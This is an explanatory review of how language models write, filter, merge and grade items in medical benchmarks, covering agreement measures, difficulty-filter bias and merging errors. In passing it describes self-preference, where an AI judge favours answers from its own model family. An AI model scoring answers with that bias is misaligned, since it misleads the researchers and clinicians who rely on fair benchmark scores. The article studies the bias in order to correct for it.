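# Language models as annotators and judges in medical benchmarks: reliability, merging of overlapping answers, and self-preference

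## How language models take part in building a medical benchmark

A medical benchmark is a standard test of how well an AI system answers clinical questions. Researchers give each system the same cases, compare its answers with reference answers and publish a score. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt. In recent years researchers have also used language models to build and grade the tests. Models write candidate answers, remove unsuitable ones, combine duplicates, extract facts from patient notes and score other models' answers. Mistakes in this work affect the benchmark's scores and can look like mistakes by the model being tested.

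A benchmark typically has four parts: cases, options, an answer key and a scoring rule. MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical examination questions, has all four in their simplest form. Its English test set contains 1,273 questions, each with four options. The key marks one option as correct, and the score is the share of questions a model gets right. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used this test set to compare 28 model configurations.

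Many newer benchmarks ask for free-text answers because doctors do not choose from four options when they treat patients. Grading these answers takes a more elaborate key, often a rubric, which lists criteria that an answer should meet or avoid and gives each a number of points. LiveMedBench, for instance, has 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) defines the score for one case as the sum of p_i × m_i divided by P⁺, where p_i is the number of points for criterion i, m_i records whether the answer met it, and P⁺ is the total of the positive points. Each case's score is limited to a fixed range, and the overall score is the average over all cases.

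The answer key is the expensive part of a medical benchmark because it depends on physicians' time, which is harder to buy more of than computing time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes expert annotation as slow and costly enough to restrict the size of datasets. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single label may require a physician to read a patient's chart and exercise clinical judgment.

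Building a medical benchmark can take a lot of physicians' time. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes NOHARM, a benchmark of advice on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. It covers 4,249 possible clinical actions drawn up from 100 base cases, which is less than a tenth of the number of test questions in MedQA. Three physicians rated each action, so the panel of 29 gave 12,747 ratings, or roughly 440 each.

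Benchmark builders divide the work between people and models in different ways. Physicians built all 1,536 items of the benchmark in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), and automation began at the grading stage. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) presents BRIE, a test of finding information in health records. A model drafted its questions, answers and supporting facts, two clinicians then reviewed each entry, and 508 questions remained after filtering. The time needed for review can also limit a benchmark's size. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), reviewers had time for only 110 machine-generated cases and rejected 60, leaving a benchmark of 50.

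### One case through six operations

An invented patient, a 71-year-old woman, sees her doctor after three days of fever and cough, and the doctor suspects pneumonia. The patient once had an anaphylactic reaction to penicillin. Her breathing rate was 31 a minute on arrival and 22 an hour later. The benchmark question is what the doctor should do next.

In the first step, called generating, the builders prompt several models for good and bad options. The models return many, including "order a chest X-ray", "obtain a chest radiograph", "start doxycycline", "start amoxicillin", "refer to the emergency department" and "treat as appropriate". Amoxicillin is a useful distractor, a wrong option that looks plausible, because it is a penicillin. Wu and colleagues ran this step with eight models and collected 17,278 options, a median of 179 per case.

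Filtering removes actions the benchmark cannot use, such as "treat as appropriate," which no physician could rate. It can also wrongly discard a correct but unusual action if the filtering model does not associate that action with pneumonia.

The list still contains both a chest X-ray and a chest radiograph, which are the same test, so merging treats them as one option. This keeps the key tidy and saves physicians a great deal of time. A physician working with two models condensed NOHARM's 17,278 options to 4,249. Without that step, three ratings per option would have meant nearly 52,000 ratings. The risk is that a model can merge options that are similar but not equivalent. If it merges "start amoxicillin" and "start doxycycline" into "start an oral antibiotic", the merged option omits the difference that matters most for this patient.

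A model may also work on the case itself, by summarising a long record into a short vignette or extracting particular facts from it. Its choice of facts can change the answer key even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the key depends on CURB-65, a pneumonia severity score that gives one point for age 65 or over and another for a breathing rate of 30 or more. A patient who meets both criteria on arrival scores 2, which suggests hospital assessment. If the model extracts her later breathing rate of 22 instead, she scores 1 and the keyed answer becomes treatment at home.

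A model under test then answers the question in free text: "Get imaging of the chest, start doxycycline and have her assessed in hospital today." Matching means deciding which entries in the key this answer covers. Doxycycline is easy to match, but it is harder to tell whether "imaging of the chest" amounts to "order a chest X-ray", since a CT scan is imaging too. NOHARM's automated grader extracts the actions from an answer and labels each entry in the key as not addressed, partially addressed or fully addressed. Wu and colleagues found it very strict, often counting an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

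Finally, judging turns the answer into a score. In some benchmarks, the judge (a model that scores another model's answer) reads the whole response and checks it against a rubric criterion such as "takes the penicillin allergy into account". In NOHARM, most of the judgment is in matching the answer to actions that physicians have rated from 1 to 9, and those ratings then determine the score. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a harm of commission. A judge can misread an answer or favour answers from its own model family, a bias known as self-preference.

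### Building the key and scoring against it

Generating, filtering and merging happen once, while researchers build the benchmark, whereas matching and judging happen every time someone tests a model. Extraction can happen at either stage. NOHARM's grader extracts actions from each new answer, but MedCalc-Bench, a 2024 test of medical score calculation, used extraction to produce its answer key. GPT-3.5 paired patient notes with suitable calculators, GPT-4 extracted the clinical values, and scripts then computed about 11,100 reference answers across 55 calculators.

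Mistakes that models make later in the process are easier to repair. If a judge misreads the pneumonia answer, researchers who kept the answer can run another judge on it. Wu and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the model that reviews their grader's output, first with one from Anthropic and then with a different Google model, and compared the results with physicians' labels. Replacing the eight models that wrote the options would be harder, because physicians would have to rate the new options.

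A mistake in the key also affects every later test. If physicians approve the merged option "start an oral antibiotic" for the woman with the penicillin allergy, every model that later recommends amoxicillin gets credit, however good the judge is. If the key wrongly lists sending her home as correct, a stronger model that correctly refers her to hospital loses points. Such errors may remain in the key years after the model that introduced them is retired. Anthropic used MedCalc-Bench in 2026 for the launch of Claude for Healthcare. Ye and colleagues audited the benchmark and found that a substantial share of its original labels were likely wrong or impossible to compute.

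Much of this practice began with GPT-4-class models, which are general-purpose language models about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Stronger models have replaced them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, after announcing the change in January (OpenAI, 2026). It kept them available for longer through its programming interface, which researchers' software uses to call the models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the first version of GPT-4o, and Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that the older GPT-4 versions went offline that day. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o for 14 January 2027.

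Researchers were still grading with these models in the autumn of 2026. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-family models were the most common judges in the healthcare studies it surveyed. Researchers tend to keep a benchmark's original judge because a new one could shift the scores. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade answers to LiveMedBench and to HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations, partly to stay consistent with the settings of the benchmarks' creators. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade more than 41,000 rubric criteria with HealthBench's original grading prompt. Most researchers will have to choose another judge after January, but the labels that GPT-4-class models helped to make will stay in a benchmark until somebody corrects them.

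### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers test whether a model can stand in for a physician by having both label the same items and comparing the results. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the two give the same label. It can greatly overstate the model's reliability when one label is much more common than the other.

Suppose a judge and a physician each mark 100 answers to the pneumonia case, and each marks 90 of them correct.

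| | Physician: correct | Physician: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Judge: incorrect | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 83 correct answers and 3 incorrect ones, so agreement is 86%. But two raters who each marked 90 answers correct at random, without reading any, would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

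The observed agreement p_o is 0.86. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the probability that both say "correct" plus the probability that both say "incorrect", or 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.04 / 0.18, about 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. By a common convention, values above 0.61 count as substantial agreement. Kappa is so low here because the judge passed seven of the ten answers that the physician marked incorrect, as the table shows.

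Statisticians disagree about whether kappa should be this strict. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared two tables, both with 85% agreement. Kappa was 0.70 where the labels split about evenly and 0.32 where one label dominated. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) report a more extreme case in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals, and kappa was only 0.04 despite 84% observed agreement. Zec and colleagues consider such values misleading and recommend Gwet's AC1, which makes a smaller allowance for chance agreement when one label dominates.

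Kappa's strictness seems useful for evaluating judges of medical answers. A judge that marked all 100 answers correct without reading them would agree with the physician 90% of the time, more often than the judge in the table, but its kappa would be exactly 0. AC1 would be about 0.89 for this useless judge and 0.83 for the one in the table, which is the wrong order for anybody who wants a judge to catch errors. However, kappa values from two benchmarks are hard to compare if the share of correct answers differs between them.

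It is safer to report several measures of agreement together. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) checked a judge against one medical student and reported both an agreement rate above 85% on each of three benchmarks and an overall kappa of 0.713. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for its human raters. It also warns that several model judges can agree with one another and still be wrong by a human standard, and this warning applies to every measure of agreement.

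Three other measures appear often in this literature. Macro F1 suits yes-or-no rubric criteria and is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A label's F1 score combines the share of the judge's uses of that label that were right with the share of its true instances that the judge found. In the table above, macro F1 is about 0.61, the average of 0.92 for "correct" and 0.30 for "incorrect". The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores and measures the share of their variation that comes from real differences between cases, not from differences between raters. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no reliability. It works with any number of raters, ordered or numerical scales, and missing ratings.

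## Generating and filtering questions and answer options

Some benchmark builders collect questions from medical examinations. Others have a language model write them, often from a patient's record. The record keeps the questions realistic and gives reviewers something to check the answers against. *EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write questions about hospital discharge summaries, the notes doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. Models also wrote the questions for MedEvalArena, another medical benchmark, and eight models wrote the answer options for NOHARM.

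### How GPT-4 wrote EHRNoteQA

Kweon and colleagues sampled 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one to three discharge summaries. GPT-4 wrote one item per patient in two steps, at a total cost of about $3,000.

In the first prompt, GPT-4 received the patient's summaries in date order and had to write one question that a doctor might really ask. The question had to have a clear answer in the summaries, and it could not be too easy or answerable without them. GPT-4 also had to give the answer with a short reason.

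The second prompt gave GPT-4 the question and the summaries and asked for five options, one of them correct. Each distractor had to use material from the patient's own summaries but still be wrong. GPT-4 then had to paraphrase the options to match in format and length, and explain why each distractor was wrong but tempting.

These rules are meant to stop a model from spotting the answer by its appearance, but one of them may create a new clue. Writers of test questions often make the correct option the longest, so the prompt instructed GPT-4 not to make it the longest. If GPT-4 always followed this instruction, a test-taker who noticed the pattern could rule out the longest option and guess among four instead of five.

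Three clinicians then reviewed the items over two months. They removed questions that were clinically unimportant or that no physician would ask, and revised much of what remained.

| Part of the item | Number reviewed | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole item | 1,000 | 38 removed | 4% |
| Question | 962 | 206 revised | 21% |
| Correct answer | 962 | 338 revised | 35% |
| Distractor | about 3,850 | 966 revised | 25% |

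The 35% overstates GPT-4's error rate, because clinicians also changed answers to fit questions they had reworded. But they reworded only 206 questions, so at least 132 of the revised answers, or 14% of all answers, belonged to questions they had left alone. They revised those answers because they found them inaccurate or incomplete. In one case, GPT-4 gave a patient's discharge diagnosis as seizure disorder and polysubstance abuse, and the clinician changed it to constipation.

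Only one clinician reviewed each item, so there is no way to tell how often a second clinician would have made the same changes. The low removal rate is also atypical. Reviewers of the benchmark in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* rejected 60 of 110 machine-generated cases.

Some evidence suggests that the revised questions measure something useful. Kweon and colleagues had clinicians grade 19 models on questions that other medical experts had written about discharge summaries, and compared the resulting rankings with those from EHRNoteQA. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.77 and 0.81 for the free-text version of EHRNoteQA, compared with 0.50 to 0.68 for MedQA.

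That comparison left out OpenAI's models, however, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 gained from answering questions it had drafted. GPT-4 did score highest of the 27 models on EHRNoteQA, though this may be because it was the strongest model tested. On the multiple-choice questions with shorter records, it scored 97%, against 94% for Llama 3 70B, the best model from outside OpenAI.

### Writing distractors

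A distractor is only useful if a test-taker needs the record, or some medical knowledge, to reject it. One EHRNoteQA question asks how doctors treated a woman's adnexal mass, a growth near the uterus. The correct answer is removal of the uterus and of both ovaries and fallopian tubes. As a distractor, GPT-4 wrote that the patient "was given discharge medications like Trazodone and Clonazepam", which does not sound like a treatment for a growth. The clinician replaced it with the same operation on the right ovary and tube only, which nobody can reject without checking the record.

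Some poor distractors remained after the review. An option in another question says that a patient's dose of irbesartan, a blood pressure drug, "was increased from 150 mg daily to 37.5 mg daily". That is a decrease, so a test-taker can dismiss the option without knowing anything about the patient.

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, used models to add distractors to human-written questions. Their benchmark has 4,460 difficult questions, mostly from American licensing and specialty examinations. They dropped distractors that few human test-takers had chosen, then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new ones until each text-only question had ten options. They always kept the correct answer and at least two of the original distractors, so models wrote up to seven of the ten. Random guessing now scores only 10%, but the added options also introduced mistakes. Physicians who reviewed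 the questions flagged 399 of the text-only ones, about 15%, for "inapplicable options".

Bad distractors can also give away the answer to a model that has not seen the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Shown only the options, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the correct one 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Rewriting the distractors lowered its accuracy to 17%. Options that produce accuracy so far below chance still reveal information about the answer, because a test-taker could do better than guessing by avoiding whichever option looks most correct.

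The leak depended on the format of the options. Ovcharov found no leak in a second legal benchmark, whose options, such as "i and iii", only refer to numbered statements in the question. Many medical options are complete statements, so they could leak in the same way as the Ukrainian ones.

### Filtering for relevance

After assembling a pool of items, benchmark builders filter it. A relevance filter removes items that do not belong in the benchmark, a validity filter removes items that lack a single defensible answer, and a difficulty filter removes items that strong models already solve.

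Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) built *VITAL*, a benchmark of health values, from existing surveys, polls and collections of moral dilemmas. It tests how well models reflect the range of opinion on matters such as vaccination and end-of-life care. FLAN-T5, a model much smaller than GPT-4, filtered the items for relevance, leaving about 18,800. GPT-4o was used only afterwards, to summarise clusters of items by topic.

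The filtering prompt gave FLAN-T5 five labelled examples and asked for a yes or no on each new item. "Abstain from vaccination" was labelled yes, and "Making your employees work over the weekend" was labelled no. "Washing hands regularly to prevent infection" was also labelled no, presumably because few people object to it. The single label therefore combined whether an item concerned health with whether people disagreed about it.

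People then checked 10% of the items that FLAN-T5 had kept and judged 80% of them to be health-related. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.49. The health-related share of the whole benchmark may be slightly lower, because about four-fifths of VITAL's items test whether a model can answer from a specified point of view, and the checkers judged only 75.6% of those to be health-related. Weighting each type of item by its share of the benchmark gives about 77%, which would leave more than 4,000 items that people would judge off-topic.

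Some of these are easy to see in the topic clusters. One cluster has 88 items about killing animals, insects and pests, and another covers spanking children and making them eat vegetables. Shetty and colleagues argue that items like "Spanking my children" could count as health-related because of their indirect effects. The checkers' modest agreement suggests that the boundary is unclear. If so, a better model would not fix the problem without a better definition.

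The check also covered only the items that the filter kept, so it doesn't measure how many relevant items FLAN-T5 discarded. Somebody would have to read a sample of the rejects to estimate that. For a clinical benchmark, discarding relevant items is probably the more serious error, because a reviewer can spot and delete an irrelevant option but will not notice that a correct but unusual treatment is missing from the list.

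### Filtering for validity

An item can fail a validity check because its keyed answer is wrong, two options are defensible, or no option is. GPT-4's original question about the patient with constipation had two of these faults. The keyed answer was wrong, and it included "seizure disorder", which many clinicians use interchangeably with "epilepsy", one of the distractors.

Models can check for such faults. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which is not about medicine, describes a filter that gives a model the question and the reference answer. The filter drops the question if the model judges that answer invalid or worse than a common alternative. It also drops questions the model judges contradictory (neither answer fits) or underspecified (both fit).

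This kind of filter is limited by the model's knowledge. If the filtering model makes the same error as the model that wrote the item, the wrong key will pass. The filter may also discard a sound question because its key is right but surprising. Suppose a specialist writes a case in which the usual antibiotic is wrong because of a rare interaction. A model that misses the interaction will choose the usual antibiotic and reject the item, although a hard medical benchmark should include such cases.

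A stricter method keeps an item only if a model can reach the reference answer. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to worked explanations of medical answers. GPT-4o wrote about 45,000 explanations and then had to answer each question using only the explanation. *MedReason* kept the roughly 32,000 that led to the correct answer. This rule makes sense for training data, which *MedReason* was preparing, but keeping only the questions that GPT-4o could answer in a benchmark would raise GPT-4o's score.

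Comparing a strong model with a weak one is another way to find faulty questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, questions on which the weaker model does better often have a problem, such as a plausible but incorrect answer marked as correct. The weaker model gives that answer and gets credit, while the stronger one answers correctly and is marked wrong. The comparison can't identify faulty questions with certainty, but physicians can use it to decide which questions to check first.

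### Filtering for difficulty

Filtering questions by difficulty became attractive as models approached full marks on older tests. OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 96% on MedQA by late 2024, which left little room for a better model to score higher. Zuo and colleagues began with 37,543 questions for MedXpertQA and kept fewer than one in eight.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 37,543 |
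| After filtering by human performance | 10,146 |
| After filtering by model performance | 4,737 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 4,683 |
| After expert review | 4,460 |

To find questions that people found hard, the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far test-takers' choices were from the correct answer. For a question with N options it is

B = (1/N) × Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)²

where y_i is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and ŷ_i is the share of test-takers who chose option i. Suppose that 70% of test-takers choose the correct one of four options and 10% choose each of the others. The score is (0.3² + 3 × 0.1²) / 4, or 0.03. If only 40% are right and the rest divide evenly, it rises to 0.12.

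Filtering with models then removed more than half of the remaining questions. Three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, InternLM2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) attempted each text-only question four times, and a question was removed if any of them answered it correctly all four times. Three similar models did the same for questions with images. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered questions, and the researchers kept those that every model answered incorrectly.

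This approach tends to keep questions with wrong keys because they look very difficult. If 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the filtering model can answer 90% of the others, the filter removes 873 of the 970 sound questions and leaves 97. It keeps nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, since the model's correct answers do not match their keys. The share of questions with wrong keys therefore rises from 3% to about 24%. A stronger filtering model would raise it further.

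Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered general language test sets with each of 18 models. The stronger the filtering model, the less human annotators had agreed about the labels of the questions that remained. They could not tell whether those questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Human review after the filter is therefore essential. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a non-medical benchmark, four models screened 2,200 generated questions, and people then reviewed all 1,013 that at most two models had answered correctly. For MedXpertQA, physicians reviewed every question left after filtering, deleted 223, and corrected most of the others in which they found errors.

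### Why the filtering model loses points

Difficulty filtering also distorts comparisons between models, even if every answer key is correct. Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, but not the same 70.

| | B correct | B incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| A incorrect | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The builders use A as the filter and remove the 70 questions it answered correctly. Of the remaining 30, B answered 20 correctly and A answered none. The two models were equally good on the full set, but B now scores 67% and A scores 0%. Answers vary between runs, so A would probably get a few right on a second attempt. If it got six right, it would score 20%, still far behind B.

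The size of this selection effect depends on how far the models' mistakes overlap. If B had failed on exactly the same 30 questions as A, both would score zero. Models built on the same foundation tend to make similar mistakes, so filtering with one can also penalise the others. In the experiments by Phang and colleagues, almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same underlying model, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. The rankings were also generally unstable. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. With scores so close together, a few questions could change the order.

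Ovcharov's experiment shows the effect in newer models. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options and removed the questions it answered correctly in at least five of eight attempts. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku's accuracy fell from 38% to 20%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, still answered 52% of the same questions correctly from the options alone. GPT-5.6 is a stronger model, so the selection of questions does not explain the whole gap. Most of the other models tested did little better than chance, so it seems that a filter can work for models of similar or lower ability but fail for better ones.

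The size of the effect is harder to judge in MedXpertQA. GPT-4o helped to filter the questions but scored 30% on the text-only part, the best result among models without extended reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also used as a filter, scored 21%, behind the 24% of DeepSeek-V3, which was not used. Selection would produce this gap, but Claude may just have been weaker on these questions, and the rewriting that followed the filtering further complicates the comparison. Separating these explanations would require scores on the unfiltered set. Selection also affects the human baseline of 43%. It comes from the examination responses that the researchers used to pick questions people found hard, so the medical students and trainees who gave those responses would have done better on the full collection.

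Some researchers are less worried about the choice of filter. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a single model, gpt-oss-120b, both writes and filters questions that combine looking up facts with calculation. Of the questions it kept, 78.8% also passed a filter that used a weaker Llama model, and the reference answers to these were identical. The paper therefore treats the filtering model as a setting that affects how difficult the questions are, not which answers are valid. This is convincing for the answers because a program computes them, though builders of medical benchmarks can seldom compute the right treatment that way. But the Llama filter would have rejected about a fifth of the questions, and even with identical answers, gpt-oss-120b could score lower than an equally able model on questions chosen because they were hard for gpt-oss-120b.

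The selection effect works in the opposite direction to self-preference, which raises the score a judge gives its own answers. If builders use one model both to filter a benchmark and to grade the answers, the two biases could partly cancel, leaving a score that looks fair but contains both. Phang and colleagues advise builders to test a wide range of models and not to measure a benchmark's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

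## Merging overlapping answer options

When several models write options for the same patient, they mostly propose the same tests and treatments in different words, so the list still contains duplicates after filtering. Merging them stops one action from counting several times, but merging errors are hard to spot afterwards because a reader of the finished key sees one option and cannot tell that it used to be two.

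### Four kinds of overlap

Answer options can overlap in several ways. "Order an HIV blood test" and "order an HIV screen" are synonyms for most purposes. "Start an antibiotic" is broader than "start doxycycline". Doxycycline and azithromycin are different antibiotics but may be acceptable alternatives, in which case the patient needs only one. A comprehensive metabolic panel, a standard group of blood tests, includes a creatinine test, so a doctor who orders the panel does not need to order creatinine separately.

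| Relation | Example | Fair credit for an answer that names only one |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | HIV blood test, HIV screen | Full credit for either |
| Broader and narrower term | An antibiotic, doxycycline | Full credit for doxycycline; credit for "an antibiotic" only if any antibiotic would do |
| Acceptable alternative | Doxycycline, azithromycin | Full credit for either, and no penalty for omitting the other |
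| Inclusion | Metabolic panel, creatinine test | The panel covers both; the creatinine test covers only itself |

Merging two answer options makes them interchangeable, which is right only if they are synonyms. If a benchmark builder merges two different antibiotics, for example, an answer that prescribes one is scored the same as an answer that prescribes both.

Even answers that look synonymous can differ in some cases. A chest X-ray and a portable chest X-ray serve the same purpose for most patients, but a patient who is too unstable to leave intensive care can only have the portable one. A method that merges answers without using the case will miss such differences.

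### How NOHARM condensed its list

Wu and colleagues used eight models to write NOHARM's options: four from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini), two from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4), one from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and one from DeepSeek (R1). Every option gave a category and then an order, as in "Medication: order prednisone 20 mg PO daily for 5 days", where PO means by mouth. This format removes many differences in phrasing, but merging the options still requires deciding whether 20 mg and 40 mg are the same option.

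A physician condensed the 17,278 options to 4,249 by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with manual review, to group identical or very similar ones. Both models had also written some of the options. The final list has about 42 options per case, each standing for roughly four original ones. A physician checked them all for clinical plausibility before the panel rated them.

In prompted grouping, a model reads a list of answers and proposes which ones belong together. The method's main advantage is flexibility, since the prompt can include the patient's history and an instruction to keep different doses apart. However, the groups may change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the list or the version of the model, so a second run may not reproduce the first.

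Wu and colleagues do not report an error rate for the merging. The plausibility check does not measure it either, because an option such as "start an oral antibiotic" is plausible even if it combines two drugs that should have stayed separate. To estimate the rate, a second physician could read the original options behind a sample of 300 final ones, about 1,200 short lines, and mark any that should not have been merged. The same physician could then check some of the final lists for duplicates that the merging missed. This would be little work compared with the 12,747 ratings the panel gave.

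### Rating and scoring the merged options

Three physicians rated each option without seeing one another's ratings. Depending on the specialty, they were either three specialists or two specialists and an internist. Their nine-point scale combines the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, a procedure for asking experts whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms, with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. A rating above 7 means leaving the action out would cause at least moderate harm, and options rated in the middle of the scale count as uncertain.

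Wu and colleagues called three ratings concordant if they fell within a three-point span, such as 7, 8 and 9. By this standard, the physicians were concordant on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options, and 84% reached near-perfect concordance, such as 8, 8 and 9. These figures exclude the uncertain options, on which physicians probably disagree more. The figures also do not test the merging, because all three physicians rated the same merged wording. The physicians could have agreed that an antibiotic was appropriate while each had a different drug in mind.

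NOHARM does not rely on merging for every kind of overlap. Its original scoring kept some related options separate and linked them with three rules:

- If two options are equivalent alternatives, an answer that recommends one loses nothing for omitting the other.
- If one alternative is better, an answer that recommends the worse one loses the difference between their harm levels.
- If one appropriate action supersedes others, as a metabolic panel supersedes a creatinine test, an answer that recommends the larger action loses nothing for omitting the smaller ones.

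Linking takes more work than merging because physicians must rate every option, but it preserves the differences between them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real medical decisions depend on one another in more complicated ways than these rules allow.

The 2026 version of NOHARM combines the results into a severity-weighted F1 score, which rewards a model for covering appropriate actions and penalises it for recommending harmful ones. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. An answer gets half credit if it only partly addresses an option, for instance by naming the right drug at a different dose.

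Wu and colleagues validated the model that applies these rules by comparing its judgments with physicians' judgments on 1,410 labels. The model agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.804 and 0.784 respectively. They used linearly weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between "partially addressed" and "fully addressed" as less serious than one between "not addressed" and "fully addressed". This is good evidence that the model can match answers to the options in the key, but it does not show that those options are the right ones.

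Wu and colleagues also caution that the benchmark may favour generalist models. All eight models that wrote the options were general-purpose, so a useful action that such models rarely propose was less likely to reach the key. If it was missing from the key, a specialised clinical system would get no credit for recommending it. Clinical systems that retrieve information from medical sources still outperformed generalist models in the 2026 results, so any such advantage was too small to decide the ranking, though the choice of options may have narrowed the clinical systems' lead.

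### What a missed merge does to a score

A missed merge leaves one action in the answer key under several names. Suppose the right plan for a patient has four actions: an HIV test, an electrocardiogram (ECG), an antibiotic and a follow-up visit. If the models phrased the HIV test in three ways and nobody merged them, the key has six entries. The score is the share of entries that an answer covers.

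| Answer | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| HIV test and ECG | 4 of 6 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Antibiotic and ECG | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Both answers contain two of the four actions, but the first scores twice as high before merging because its HIV test matches three entries. If a stricter matching rule credited only the entry with the closest wording, both answers would score 2 of 6, but a complete answer could score only 4 of 6.

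Severity weights enlarge the error. If omitting the HIV test is a severe harm with a weight of 24, the second answer receives a penalty of 72 for one mistake. Duplicates of a harmful option likewise inflate the penalty for an answer that recommends it. Duplicates could therefore distort the balance between harms of omission and harms of commission. In the original version of NOHARM, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors, and leftover duplicates could have raised or lowered that figure.

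Missed merges may also favour the models that wrote the options. An action that all eight models propose will appear in more wordings than an action that only one proposes, which gives the merger more chances to miss a duplicate. The most popular actions would then tend to carry extra weight.

Wu and colleagues also reported the share of cases in which a model made at least one severe error, which was as high as 22.2%. Counting the same error three times does not change this share.

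### What a false merge hides

A false merge combines options that a physician would rate differently. Suppose a patient with abdominal pain needs a CT scan but once had a life-threatening reaction to contrast, the dye that makes blood vessels and organs easier to see. The models propose "CT of the abdomen without contrast" and "CT of the abdomen with contrast". Physicians would probably rate the first 8 and the second 1. Merging them into "order a CT of the abdomen" makes the score depend on which scan the physicians picture.

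If the raters all picture the safe scan, without contrast, they rate the option 8, and an answer that orders contrast earns credit for an appropriate action instead of the penalty for a severe harm. If they all picture the dangerous scan, with contrast, they rate the option 1, and an answer that correctly orders a scan without contrast is penalised.

The physicians may also picture different scans and disagree. NOHARM's original scoring recorded a harm as severe only if all three raters called it severe, and otherwise downgraded it. Vague wording could therefore cause a dangerous action to be rated as less harmful than it is. With the later weights, downgrading a harm from severe to moderate would reduce the penalty from 24 to 8.

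Merging answers that differ only in dosing or side of the body can give a harmful answer the same credit as a correct one. Methotrexate 15 mg once a week is an ordinary treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, but the same dose every day can kill. A merged option that only says "start methotrexate" would give both orders equal credit. Similarly, if a patient's right lung has collapsed, draining air from around the left lung does not help and may injure the healthy side.

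False merges are also harder to notice than missed ones. A physician who rates three versions of "order an HIV test" in one list can report the repetition, but one who rates "order a CT of the abdomen" has no reason to suspect that the list once included two different scans. Builders who are unsure about a pair should therefore usually leave it separate. In NOHARM, keeping another 500 options separate would have added 1,500 ratings, an increase of about 12%. That is substantial extra work, but builders can still merge separate options later, whereas they cannot divide the ratings of a merged option between the originals.

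### How similar options chain together

Merging becomes riskier when builders compare options two at a time. Suppose the list also includes "CT of the abdomen". A reviewer might reasonably merge it with "CT of the abdomen with contrast" in one comparison and "CT of the abdomen without contrast" in another, since the short form could mean either scan. Together, these merges put the safe scan and the dangerous one in the same group, although nobody judged those two to be equivalent.

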